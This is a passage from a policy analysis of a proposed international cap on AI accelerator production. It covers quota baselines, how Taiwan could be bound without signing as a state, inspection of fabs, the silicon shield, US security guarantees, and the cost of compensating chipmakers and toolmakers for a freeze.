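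ASML and Tokyo Electron would sell the machines for the extra fabs. They could have their best years just before a freeze, so the Netherlands and Japan might not hurry to finish the negotiations.

The baseline date matters because so many fabs are under construction. TSMC plans 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and another five or six abroad, according to 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026). A baseline at the end of 2026 would leave out the second Arizona fab and a new three-nanometre fab in Tainan, Taiwan, due in the first half of 2027. A baseline at the end of 2028 would probably include both, along with another Tainan fab and TSMC's second Japanese one. Most of the big new memory fabs won't start production until 2028, according to IT之家.

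Negotiators could prevent a rush by choosing a date that had already passed. But companies with half-built fabs would then get no quota for those fabs, despite the money they had already spent, and their governments would demand exceptions.

Basing quotas on past output would encourage companies to make more accelerators during the baseline period. Small changes to the period's dates could also greatly change a company's quota. The total computing power of the TPUs shipped by Google's supplier Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If the treaty gave quotas to chip designers, using the third quarter as the baseline instead of the second could have doubled the output on which Broadcom based its claim.

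### When is a chip an AI chip?

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that inspectors would probably have to distinguish AI chips from other chips, as American export controls do. Companies would then want to label as many products as possible as AI chips before the baseline date, to earn a larger quota, and as few as possible afterwards, so that more of their output escaped the cap. Using one definition for both periods would help, but companies could still redesign their chips. Nvidia did this after the United States restricted exports to China in 2022, making versions that stayed just within the limits.

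If the treaty counted packages, a company could also make each accelerator larger without exceeding its quota. TSMC already mass-produces packages 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and it plans packages of 14 times that area for 2028, according to 聯合新聞網. Each of those could hold about two and a half times as much silicon. Counting computing power would prevent this, but inspectors would need to agree on a way to measure it.

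Companies might also move to countries with quotas to spare. If Japan received a quota reserved for newcomers, TSMC, the largest producer, could try to claim it through its plant in Kumamoto. To prevent this, the treaty would have to reserve the quota for companies new to making accelerators, not just for countries new to it.

### Which rule would each government support?

None of the four governments appears to have stated a preference, so the choices below are inferences from what each would gain.

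Taiwan would probably support dividing the cap by past output, with an early baseline and fixed national shares. Equal cuts would be an acceptable second choice. TSMC might prefer to have output counted by who owns a factory rather than where it is located, because it could then decide where to produce and bargain with both Taipei and Washington. Taiwan's government would find that harder to accept, since TSMC could stay profitable while production left the island.

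South Korea would probably want separate rules for memory and processors. In memory, a rule based on past output or equal cuts would give it about four-fifths of HBM under any recent baseline. Seoul would still have to choose between an early baseline, which would favor SK Hynix, and a later one, which would favor Samsung, unless the treaty gave it a single national quota to divide itself. In processors, Samsung would gain most from a rule based on installed capacity. If South Korea could get the rule it wanted for only one of the two, it would probably choose memory, which brings in far more money.

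Japan would probably prefer a reserve, because dividing the cap by past output or through equal cuts would leave Rapidus with nothing. It would also have reason to ask that output be counted by location, which would give it some say over foreign-owned fabs it had subsidised. A baseline year of 2029 or later might serve Japan almost as well as a reserve if Rapidus had begun selling AI chips by then.

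The Netherlands makes no accelerators, so it would get no quota under any of these rules. It would care instead about how many chipmaking machines its firms could sell under each one. If production moved from Taiwan to the United States, chipmakers would need to buy machines for new American fabs even though world output stayed flat, unless they shipped used ones from Taiwan. The Dutch government could therefore support the rule that Taiwan feared most.

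## Could Taiwan be bound by an agreement it may not be allowed to sign?

Taiwan makes most of the world's leading-edge processors, but only about a dozen states recognise it, and Beijing opposes its joining any treaty as a state. The United States and China could therefore negotiate a cap on Taiwan's main industry without Taiwan taking part. Taiwan could still take on binding obligations, as it has several times through arrangements that didn't require it to sign as a state. These arrangements differ mostly in how much say they give Taiwan.

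| Form | Precedent | Taiwan's say over the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Separate customs territory | World Trade Organization | Full member with a vote |
| "Fishing entity" | Pacific fisheries commissions | Takes part in decisions, sometimes with limits on holding office |
| Three-way inspection agreement | Nuclear safeguards | A party to its own agreement, but no seat at the inspecting agency |
| Unilateral compliance | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | None |
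| Contract with TSMC | American licences for its Chinese plant | None for the government |

A treaty that left Taiwan's status unsettled would create a serious problem. Under MIRI's draft, which reserves AI chipmaking for member states, TSMC could not operate until the members had decided that status. Beijing might claim that its signature covered the island. If quotas went to countries, TSMC's output would then count toward China's quota, which neither Taipei nor Washington could accept.

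### Seats under another name

The WTO admits customs territories that run their own foreign trade, whether or not they are states. Taiwan joined in January 2002, three weeks after China, as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", or Chinese Taipei for short. It accepts new WTO agreements in its own right, including one on fisheries subsidies (World Fishing & Aquaculture, *Chinese Taipei accepts subsidies agreement*). A chip agreement could also admit Taiwan as a customs territory, since a customs territory can control exports without claiming to be a country.

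Fisheries bodies use a different label for Taiwan, "fishing entity". WCPFC's *Arrangement for the Participation of Fishing Entities* (2000) established Taiwan's role in the Pacific tuna commission. In it, Taiwan, under the name Chinese Taipei, declares its intent to be bound by the commission's rules once it has met its own legal requirements. Taiwan's representative signed the text with the conference chairman, so no government had to sign a treaty with Taiwan.

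Taiwan also helped negotiate a convention for the North Pacific with China, the United States, Japan and others. An official explained in the Taipei Times (2013) that Taiwan can vote in the resulting commission but cannot supply its chair or vice-chair.

The tuna commission even ties part of Taiwan's quota to monitoring. Under a 2023 measure, Taiwan could catch 10 percent more bigeye tuna with longlines if it showed that observers covered 10 percent of the fishing for the extra amount, according to meeting minutes published by FisheryProgress (2024). A chip treaty could similarly recognise "chipmaking entities" and allow a larger quota in return for closer inspection. However, chips matter far more to Taiwan's economy than tuna does, and Beijing might resist giving Taiwan a vote on something so important.

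Taiwan would need a written guarantee of its place in the agreement. It attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, but the invitations stopped after the Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing distrusts, returned to power. Taiwan's memberships in the WTO and fisheries organizations have lasted longer because they don't depend on a yearly invitation.

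### Following rules without a seat

Taiwan could also promise to obey a cap without joining it. An official told the Taipei Times (2009) that Taiwan could not sign the Montreal Protocol for political reasons but had followed it since 1989. The protocol restricts trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, so Taiwan also had a commercial reason to comply.

Taiwan wrote the protocol's limits into domestic rules. According to *Environmental Policies and Countermeasures for Phase-Out of Ozone-Depleting Substances (ODS)* (2024), Taiwan ended consumption of halons, used in fire extinguishers, in 1994 and of CFCs in 1996. It limited HCFCs, substitutes that also damage the ozone layer, to 65 percent of a baseline in 2004, 25 percent in 2010, 10 percent in 2015 and 0.5 percent in 2020. Taiwan's only HCFC manufacturer had stopped making them by 2006.

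Taiwan went further in February 2025, when its environment ministry banned production of 18 HFCs, which are greenhouse gases, and capped their consumption to match a later amendment to the Montreal Protocol, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Taiwan adopts new regulations on HFCs to comply with the Kigali Amendment*. Chipmakers use some of these gases to etch and clean wafers.

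Taiwan can therefore keep to a shrinking quota for decades under a treaty it did not sign. But HCFCs had substitutes, and stopping one chemical manufacturer was a small sacrifice. With accelerators, Taiwan would give up much more and still have no vote if the treaty's members later lowered the cap. It could withdraw more easily than a member could, because it would only have to change its own law, but the other producers might trust its promise less for that reason.

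A contract with TSMC would avoid the question of statehood. The United States has already attached conditions to a chip company's supply of tools, through the waiver that TSMC's Nanjing plant had until the end of 2025. A similar waiver could cover TSMC's fabs in Taiwan and require the company to stay below an output limit. If TSMC exceeded the limit, it could lose access to the tools.

Beijing might like a contract between TSMC and a foreign government because it would not raise Taiwan's international standing. Taipei would probably dislike it for the same reason, and because a company would be settling national economic policy. The contract also would not bind another Taiwanese company that entered the business. TSMC could hardly sign without Taipei's approval, so Taipei might have a veto in practice even if it took no part in the negotiations.

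### How the United States ended Taiwan's nuclear weapons work

Taiwan's secret nuclear weapons programme is the closest precedent for an outside limit on a technology it considered vital to its survival. Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, began the programme two years after China tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964, according to Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. His government wanted the ability to build a bomb quickly, without keeping a stockpile that might provoke an attack.

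In 1969 Taiwan bought a research reactor from Canada, the same model that produced the material for India's first nuclear test. The CIA estimated that the reactor could make enough plutonium for two weapons a year. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) describes this estimate and the American response, using declassified documents. Taiwan needed a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium chemically from used reactor fuel.

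The United States first tried to stop suppliers from selling to Taiwan. In early 1973 it protested in Bonn and Taipei about a planned sale, and a West German company withdrew under pressure from its country's foreign ministry, according to Burr (1999), in *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976*. Taiwan then approached Belgian, French and Dutch companies.

American officials also threatened to stop helping Taiwan's nuclear power industry, which relied on the United States for reactors and fuel. In 1976 they extended the threat to cover Taiwan's overall relations with Washington, including security, according to Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan's Nuclear History*. That September, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised to give up reprocessing. Within months, the Americans learned that Taiwan was still talking to the Dutch company, and an inspector found an opening in the reactor's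 fuel pond that the monitoring system did not cover.

The Carter administration then demanded that Taiwan suspend the reactor, hand its plutonium to the United States, end work on enrichment and heavy water (used in some reactors that can make plutonium), and avoid anything Washington judged useful for a bomb. Chiang gave in by April 1977. Taiwan closed the laboratory where it could have separated plutonium and told most of the institute's staff that the reactor had stopped for routine maintenance.

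American teams kept returning, and in 1978 one suspected a secret enrichment project. Chiang complained that the United States was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", but he gave another assurance and repeated an earlier offer to let American nuclear scientists work in Taiwan for long periods.

In 1987 Taiwan's nuclear research institute began building another facility for separating plutonium. Its deputy director, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, had been a CIA informant since 1984, and in January 1988 the CIA moved him and his family to the United States. President Chiang Ching-kuo died the same month, and the Reagan administration used Chang's evidence to press his successor, Lee Teng-hui, into stopping the work.

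American specialists dismantled the separation plant and oversaw the removal of heavy water and used fuel. Taiwan shut the research reactor, and Lee gave Reagan written guarantees. According to The Diplomat's *Taiwan’s 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019), Washington had acted quietly and avoided international forums, partly to spare Taiwan public embarrassment.

### What did Taiwan get in return?

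Taiwan mostly kept what it already had when it ended its nuclear weapons programme. Washington continued to cooperate on nuclear power, and its present agreement with "the authorities on Taiwan" has no fixed end date, according to a presidential message published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Taiwan also kept buying American weapons under the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which commits the United States to providing arms for "a sufficient self-defense capability", as reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan*. Neither Burr nor Cheung mentions a payment or a new defence promise in exchange for ending the programme.

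Taiwan's security ties weakened during these years. The United States switched recognition to Beijing in 1979, ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1980 and told China in 1982 that it would gradually reduce arms sales. Thinking Taiwan argues that fear of abandonment led Taiwan to continue the programme despite its repeated promises to stop. On this view, the United States used Taiwan's dependence to stop the programme but also gave Taiwan new reasons to restart it.

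Washington would have leverage over a chip cap similar to the leverage it had over Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme. Taiwan still depends on American weapons, and TSMC needs American tools and software, as the nuclear programme needed foreign fuel and equipment. Washington also pressed Taiwan to end the programme because it wanted better relations with Beijing, and the same wish might drive an agreement on AI. But the programme cost money and earned none, and an authoritarian government could drop it without telling voters. Taiwan's government is now elected, and many of its voters own TSMC shares and would lose money under a cap.

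Cheating would also take a different form, because a laboratory for separating plutonium can fit inside an ordinary research institute but nobody could hide a leading-edge fab. It would be harder to detect a few extra wafers in a building that legally makes thousands.

### Who would inspect the fabs?

Taiwan already admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), of which China is a member. The United States first inspected Taiwan's civil nuclear materials under a 1955 agreement, then handed the work to the IAEA. *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (IAEA, 1972) suspends American inspection rights for as long as the agency does the inspections. If the agency can no longer ensure that an item is used only for peaceful purposes, it removes the item from its list, and the American rights resume.

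These inspections continued after Taiwan left the IAEA in 1971 and after China joined in 1984. In 1998 Taiwan accepted stricter checks through an exchange of letters, before most IAEA members did, according to the *IAEA* page of Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission. A chip agreement could copy both the letters and the fallback clause. The clause might discourage Beijing from obstructing the inspectors, since American inspectors would replace them.

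Fabs would be harder to inspect in this way. In 1972, the IAEA was already under pressure to end its contacts with Taipei. American officials worried that a Taiwanese reprocessing plant would need such constant and visible inspection that the agency might have to cut them all. A fab under an output cap would probably need constant inspection too. If Beijing wanted the cap, it would have less reason to block the visits, but it could demand that inspectors apply through Beijing or describe Taiwan as a Chinese province in their reports.

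Taiwan would also worry about inspectors leaking secrets. Nuclear inspectors mainly need to account for fuel, but someone checking wafer counts inside TSMC could learn about its customers, the share of its chips that work and possibly its manufacturing methods. China's SMIC would find this valuable. Details of a fab's power and water supply could also help a military planner. Taiwan would probably insist on excluding Chinese citizens and limiting what inspectors could pass on. It could cite the IAEA's rules, which let a government reject a proposed inspector.

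American inspectors would be easier for Taipei to accept. Besides the nuclear teams of the 1970s, one precedent is a customs arrangement to post American representatives at the port of Kaohsiung and Taiwanese representatives elsewhere in return, listed in the Federal Register (2005). The two sides made the arrangement through the unofficial offices that replaced their embassies.

Beijing probably wouldn't trust American inspectors alone. In the 1970s, its diplomats privately accused Washington of supporting Taiwan's nuclear ambitions, which the United States was actually working to stop. China would have more reason to be suspicious about chips, because American companies would buy most of any hidden output. Scher and colleagues expect little trust between the parties, and their proposed agreement supports independent American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance.

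China could check part of Taiwan's output without entering a fab. If S stacks of high-bandwidth memory reach Taiwan and each accelerator needs k of them, TSMC can finish at most

N = S / k

accelerators. Suppose inspectors abroad count 48 million stacks on their way to Taiwan, and each accelerator needs eight. TSMC could then make no more than six million. If monitored data centres received 5.4 million, Taiwan would have to account for the other 600,000, which might be faulty, in storage or missing.

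This method would miss accelerators that use ordinary memory, and somebody would still have to count memory stacks in Taiwan because Micron makes memory there. Inspectors from a country without a chip industry could cover both gaps by counting finished packages instead of watching how TSMC makes them. Taipei and Beijing might both tolerate these inspectors more easily than ones chosen by the other side.

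### What would Taiwan's parties accept?

The DPP would almost certainly reject a text that let Beijing speak for Taiwan. President Lai Ching-te said in his 2024 inaugural address that the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name, and the People's Republic of China are not subordinate to each other. But the party has been flexible about names. A DPP government was in office when Taiwan signed the tuna arrangement in 2000 and when it entered the WTO, so the name "Chinese Taipei" need not be an obstacle if Taiwan also gets a vote.

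The DPP has also resisted American demands on chips. In October 2025 Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said Taiwan would not agree to an American proposal to split chip production evenly between the two countries. A DPP government would probably ask why it should accept a limit negotiated with Beijing after refusing one proposed by its main protector. It might also fear that making fewer chips would weaken the silicon shield.

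The KMT, which leads the opposition majority in the legislature, could find it easier to arrange a seat for Taiwan. It supports the "1992 Consensus", an understanding that there is one China, which each side may interpret in its own way. Beijing requires acceptance of this consensus for official talks, and Taiwan attended the World Health Assembly mostly under a KMT president. The KMT might therefore accept a body with Chinese members more readily than the DPP would.

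The party might not accept the cap itself. Its planned chip security bill would let legislators block exports of core technology, so it would have trouble defending inspections that might reveal the same technology to China. It would also probably attack any contract between TSMC and Washington that bypassed the legislature.

Unilateral compliance and a company contract, the forms Beijing could accept most easily, would therefore be among the hardest to defend in Taipei. A seat as a customs territory or "chipmaking entity" would give both Taiwanese parties a gain to show voters, but Beijing would have to let Taiwan vote on rules for an industry in which Taiwan is far ahead of China.

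## What guarantees and payments could buy consent?

On rough assumptions, a freeze would cost the main chipmakers and toolmakers about $70 billion in profit in its first year. The big technology companies could afford to cover that. Taiwan would be harder to satisfy because it would also want protection from China, and the American president has spent much of 2026 casting doubt on the protection it already has.

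### The condition for consent

A government has reason to join a cap if

R + P + S + A ≥ I + D + V.

On the left, R is the value it places on lower AI risk, P is the payments it receives, S is added security, and A is the penalties it avoids by joining. On the right, I is lost income, D is the expected damage from retaliation, and V is the leverage it loses by becoming a less important supplier.

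A large enough threat can satisfy this condition even if the government thinks the cap is worthless. That would be acquiescence. For a government to consent, the other benefits must be enough without A:

R + P + S ≥ I + D + V.

R depends on what the government believes. Suppose it would give up ten years of national output to prevent an AI catastrophe, and it thinks its signature lowers the chance of one by a percentage point. It should then value the cap at a tenth of a year's output. For South Korea that would be well over $100 billion, so a government that believed this might need little or no payment. But if it expected the other producers to hold output down without it, its signature would change little and R would be close to zero.

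The entries below are rough judgments for a freeze, based on each country's exposure and its government's statements.

| | Taiwan | South Korea | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower AI risk (R) | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Most useful payment (P) | Guaranteed orders | Guaranteed memory prices | A quota for Rapidus and money for toolmakers | Money for ASML and its suppliers |
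| Added security (S) | Badly needed but hard to believe | Some | Some | Little |
| Penalties avoided (A) | Loss of American tools and arms | Loss of licences for plants in China | Tariffs | Limits on American parts |
| Lost income (I) | Large | Large, but depends on memory prices | Moderate | Small for the country, severe for ASML |
| Retaliation if China stays out (D) | Possibly military | Trade and plants in China | Minerals | ASML's Chinese sales |
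| Lost leverage (V) | Very large if the silicon shield works | Small while memory is scarce | Moderate | Moderate |

### Does the silicon shield protect Taiwan?

According to the silicon shield argument, China would damage its own economy by attacking Taiwan, and the United States would have a reason to defend an island whose chips it cannot replace. *Το μυστικό «όπλο» αξίας 10 τρισ. της Ταϊβάν* (Sofokleous10, 2026) reports that Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, popularised the idea in 2021, and that economists have warned an invasion would cost the world economy $10 trillion.

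A 2022 industry report forecast that American economic output would fall by 11 percent if Taiwan's chips stopped arriving, according to Jacobs's *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*. New factories should raise American chip capacity by about half by 2030, but the country would still make only around 10 percent of the world's chips. Sravan Kundojjala of the research firm SemiAnalysis expects Taiwan's "silicon shield" to remain strong until the end of the decade, according to MEXC's Indonesian-language article *Apa arti kesepakatan AS-Taiwan bagi 'perisai silikon' pulau tersebut*.

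The high economic cost of an invasion does not prove that Taiwan's "silicon shield" deters China. China has not invaded Taiwan, but it also held back for decades before TSMC existed, when American naval power was enough to explain its restraint. Russia invaded Ukraine despite its large energy trade with Europe.

Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, argue that what countries trade matters more than how much. Russia could sell its oil and gas elsewhere, but nobody can easily replace ASML's machines or Japan's specialty chemicals. China might gain by seizing TSMC's fabs if they needed only Taiwanese inputs, but they depend on foreign suppliers, so China probably could not keep them running. On this view, TSMC's dependence on the Netherlands and Japan helps protect Taiwan.

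The same article describes the political scientist Dale Copeland's theory that trade discourages war only if leaders expect the trade to continue. American controls already keep TSMC's best accelerators out of China, so China would lose less by destroying the fabs than the trade figures suggest.

The silicon shield may also lead Washington to value Taiwan's chip industry more than Taiwan itself. In May 2026 Trump repeated his claim that Taiwan "stole" America's chip industry and said he wanted 40 to 50 percent of the world's chip production in the United States by the end of his term, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan declares itself 'sovereign and independent' after Trump questions US defense commitment*.

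The shield is probably one reason Beijing is cautious, though it is hard to tell how important a reason. Taiwan's government can want to keep the shield without being sure that it works, because it could not undo the mistake if it gave the shield up and then found that the shield had been preventing a war.

### Would a cap weaken the shield?

A Taiwanese critic could object that the world would need Taiwan less if it made fewer chips. Supporters of a cap could reply that limiting new output would leave the world as dependent on Taiwan as before.

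The reply is mostly right for a freeze. Suppose the world makes 100 units of advanced chips and Taiwan makes 90 of them. A war tomorrow would remove 90 units with or without a freeze. Without a freeze, world output might double to 200 while Taiwan's share fell to 75 percent as new foreign fabs opened. A war would then remove 150 units, but the rest of the world would still make 50. Under a freeze with fixed national shares, the rest of the world would make only 10. Taiwan would therefore give up some growth in its importance, but its customers would have fewer alternatives.

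The reply is much weaker if the treaty halts accelerator production instead of capping it. TSMC would still make phone chips, but governments that had just agreed to stop making accelerators would have less reason to fight for the factories that used to make them. The reply also fails if the treaty lets quotas move to Arizona, because Taiwan would lose its share of production whatever happened to total output.

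A cap could even strengthen Taiwan's silicon shield if it gave Chinese buyers a legal share of TSMC's accelerators for monitored use, because China would then lose that valuable supply in a war. The United States would have to reverse its export controls to allow this, which is unlikely for now.

### What Washington promises now

The United States has defence treaties with Japan (signed in 1960) and South Korea (1953). Under each, it would treat an armed attack on its ally as a danger to itself and act to meet that danger under its own constitutional processes. The Netherlands has NATO's Article 5, under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all, although each member decides what help to give.

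Taiwan has no such treaty. The Taiwan Relations Act commits Washington to selling the island arms and maintaining the capacity to resist an attack on it, but not to using that capacity. American presidents have usually declined to say whether they would fight, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. The policy required little of the United States in 1979 because American forces dominated the Taiwan Strait, but China's military build-up has made defending Taiwan far more costly and risky, according to Brookings' *A strategy for staying out*.

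Taiwan also relies on the Six Assurances, which President Reagan gave in 1982. One is that the United States has not agreed to consult Beijing about arms sales to Taiwan. Just before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a White House official said American policy still rested on the assurances, the Taiwan Relations Act and three joint communiqués with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Taiwan fears Trump will speak off-script on its fate in Beijing* (2026).

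Trump then discussed arms sales with Xi and appeared to dismiss the assurances as something from long ago, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026). He said he was holding back a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan and called the package a good "negotiating chip" with China. He also complained about the idea of travelling 9,500 miles to fight a war.

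Trump's officials have tried to limit the damage. In June the diplomat Michael DeSombre confirmed that Trump supported the Six Assurances, but gave no date for the arms sale (Sim, *Trump backs ‘Six Assurances’ to Taiwan but no arms sale timeline*, 2026). In September Beijing reportedly threatened to cancel Xi's visit to Washington if the United States approved the arms package (ChinaTechNews, *Arms, chips and communiqués*, 2026). The package was still awaiting approval after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Fakti's *Expert*.

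Hass (2026) warns in *Trump's dangerous Taiwan gamble* that using arms sales as leverage would destroy confidence in American commitments among allies everywhere, not just in Taiwan. The Foreign Policy Research Institute is less worried, noting that Trump's words often do not become policy, that Taiwan has strong support from both parties in Congress, and that the next president may return to a more conventional approach.

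Some evidence supports the calmer view. According to China's account, Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States "does not support" Taiwan's independence. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* notes that this is the traditional American formula, not the stronger "opposes" that Beijing wants. But whether Trump approves the delayed weapons is a better test than his wording, because approval would set him back in his dealings with Xi.

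### Could Washington offer more, and would Taiwan believe it?

Washington could replace strategic ambiguity with a clear promise to defend Taiwan. Taiwan would still have to decide how likely a future president was to keep it. If a guarantee would be worth G when honoured, and Taiwan thinks the chance of that is k, the added security is

S = k × G.

A guarantee worth 10 that Taiwan gives a 30 percent chance is worth 3. Equipment worth 4 that has already arrived is worth more.

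Taiwanese sceptics would probably mention the Budapest Memorandum. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons left on its territory when the Soviet Union collapsed. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it, but they did not promise to defend it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. The United States and Britain sent Ukraine weapons, but they did not send troops to fight.

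The comparison is imperfect because Ukraine handed over its warheads, whereas Taiwan would keep its fabs under a freeze. If Washington broke its promise, TSMC could raise output, at least until the United States cut off its supply of tools. Taiwan would therefore have some way to punish a broken promise, which Ukraine lacked, but it could not use it once a war had begun.

Goods delivered in advance would be more convincing than a new declaration. The United States could release the air-defence missiles in the delayed package and help Taiwan build gas storage, since the island's gas reserves would last only about two weeks. The missiles might arrive slowly, however, because the war with Iran has depleted important American munitions, according to CNAS's *Beijing Sees One Theater. Washington Should, Too* (2026).

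Japan and South Korea already have defense treaties with the United States, so they would probably ask for help with specific problems. Japan could ask for a shared reserve of yttrium and other minerals that China has restricted. South Korea might ask for faster American help with the nuclear-powered submarines that Trump approved in 2025. The Dutch worry more about Russia than China, and a chip treaty would be poorly suited to addressing that concern. Washington could make them a more relevant offer by dropping its threat to control ASML's sales directly.

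### Why Beijing might refuse the bargain

A guarantee that persuaded Taiwan to accept a cap could lead China to oppose it. A Biden-era article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Beijing would probably see a clear American promise to defend Taiwan as a decisive step towards recognising it as an independent country. The promise could then provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Beijing would hardly accept such a promise in exchange for fewer AI chips, especially if it thought Washington wanted the cap anyway.

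Washington could not easily solve this by offering China fewer arms sales to Taiwan in return. Hass explains that Beijing believes it already won that concession in 1982. China would not want to give up anything more for it. The offer would also reduce Taiwan's security just when the treaty depended on Taiwan's support.

A narrower promise might be acceptable to both. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992. The parties to a chip treaty could similarly promise not to attack or blockade any fab under inspection. The promise would not have to mention Taiwan's status, and it would cover Chinese fabs too. But it would protect little of the island outside the fabs, and Beijing might still reject any limit on using force in what it considers its own territory.

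### What would it cost to compensate a freeze?

The estimate below assumes that, without a freeze, AI-related chip output and profit would grow by 25 percent a year. It counts all of TSMC's high-performance computing, and a quarter of the profits of SK Hynix and Samsung's chip division, as AI-related. It also assumes that ASML and Tokyo Electron would lose about 45 percent of their present sales, and that half of the lost sales would have been profit. The growth rate, the one-quarter share for SK Hynix and Samsung, and the profit share of lost sales are guesses.

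| Lost profit | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $19 billion | $42 billion | $71 billion |
| SK Hynix and Samsung | $35 billion | $79 billion | $133 billion |
| ASML and Tokyo Electron | $17 billion | $17 billion | $17 billion |
| Total | $71 billion | $138 billion | $221 billion |

If yearly profit from capped products is A and would have grown at a rate g, a chipmaker loses

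A × ((1 + g)ⁿ − 1)

in year n. The bill therefore grows every year the freeze lasts, because the companies fall further behind where they expected to be. A fund that looked adequate at the signing would be far too small three years later.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investment in 2026, much of it on AI data centres. Compensation would equal about a tenth of that in the first year and about 30 percent in the third. These companies could probably pay, since a freeze would keep their spending on accelerators from growing. But they would be paying for chips they did not get, and their shareholders would object.

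The estimate could be far too low. If South Korea sought compensation for lost growth in all its memory profits, its part of the total would quadruple. The estimate could also be too high, because scarce chips would sell for more and chipmakers would save money on new fabs. The toolmakers would have no such savings, so a fund could start with them and pay the chipmakers later.

### Ways to pay

The closest precedent for a compensation fund is the Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, which helps developing countries meet the protocol's limits. Governments agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026, or about $320 million a year. The fund has paid producers to close, and in 2013 it agreed to give China up to $385 million, in stages and subject to checks, to end its production of HCFCs by 2030. A chip fund could copy the staged payments, but in its first year it would need about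 220 times the Multilateral Fund's yearly budget.

A chip fund should pay for lower output rather than idle machines, because companies paid to idle machines would switch off their worst ones and get more from the rest. The US government had a similar problem in 1933, when it paid cotton farmers to plough up about 10 million acres. The harvest was still about as large as the year before, partly because yields rose on the remaining land. Today the US Conservation Reserve Program pays farmers about $1.8 billion a year to leave land out of production, under contracts of 10 to 15 years that give them some certainty.

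Ecuador's experience is less encouraging. In 2007 the country offered to leave the oil under part of Yasuní National Park in the ground if other countries paid it $3.6 billion, half the income it expected from drilling. By 2013 it had received about $13 million, and the president abandoned the plan. Many governments said they valued the forest, but few wanted to pay another country to forgo sales.

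Purchase guarantees would cost less if the market stayed strong. If buyers promised SK Hynix and Samsung at least $500 per memory stack and the price fell to $400, the guarantee would cost $7.2 billion under a cap of nine million accelerators with eight stacks each. It would cost nothing if the price stayed above $500. Such a guarantee would suit South Korea, which has more to fear from falling memory prices than from a limit on volume.

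Compensation could come out of the higher chip price, so that customers would pay for it instead of governments. If a cut in output made buyers spend more on accelerators in total, the treaty could require designers such as Nvidia to pass part of the gain to TSMC and the memory makers. The toolmakers, ASML and Tokyo Electron, would still need a separate payment. At nine million accelerators a year, a levy of about $2,000 on each would cover the toolmakers' estimated losses, and a levy of about $8,000 would cover the whole bill in the first year.

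Tariff relief would be easy for Washington to offer, and it could help carmakers and other exporters outside the chip industry. But the four have reason to doubt that it would last. According to Infostart's *Donald Trump újra elővette a vámfegyvert, ami feldühítette Kínát* (2026), the Trump administration threatened new tariffs in November 2026 on 14 economies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the EU, even though some had already negotiated their rates. The EU responded that its agreed rate of 15 percent still applied.

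Access to AI services would partly address the South Korean science minister's fear of falling behind in AI. The treaty could reserve some chips for the four, or require American companies to sell them their best permitted models on the same terms as American customers. But a South Korean government that wants its own frontier model might see guaranteed access to an American one as a poor substitute.

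### The advantage of asking last

Suppose a cap is worth 100 to the governments sponsoring it, and each of the four needs 15 to cover its losses. The sponsors could pay all four and keep 40. But if the cap is useless without every signature, the last government to sign could demand its 15 plus the remaining 40. Each of the four would then want to sign last, and the talks could stall even though a deal could benefit everyone.

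The four governments would not have equal bargaining power. If a cap that included all four were worth 100 to its sponsors, and a cap without Japan were worth 80, the sponsors would pay Japan at most 20 to join. Taiwan could demand much more, because a cap that excluded TSMC would cover little AI chip output.

China and India used this kind of leverage in the ozone talks. They stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, and in 1990 its members agreed to a fund of $160 million that would grow by up to $80 million if the two joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Their delay got them a better offer but did not ruin the agreement, because the protocol had already entered into force without them.

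A chip treaty could be written to take effect only when all four governments had ratified it, so that none would have to restrain its companies while waiting for the others. It could also set payments with one published formula. That would make it harder for the last government to hold out for more money, since any increase would have to go to all four. The sponsors could threaten to stop trading with a holdout, but they would then get acquiescence rather than consent.

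### Money can stop too

In 2014 the United States pledged $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries deal with climate change. It had paid $1 billion by the time Trump took office in 2017 and stopped the payments. In 2018 he withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored the sanctions that his predecessor had lifted. If a Dutch minister agreed to a freeze in return for ten years of American money, the United States would hold at least two presidential elections before the last payment.

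A levy on accelerators would be a safer way to fund compensation than yearly votes in Congress, but courts could still strike it down. The 1933 payments to farmers came from a tax on companies that processed crops, and the Supreme Court struck down that tax in 1936. The sponsors could reduce the risk by putting a year or two of compensation into an account outside their control before the freeze began. On the estimates above, two years would require about $209 billion.

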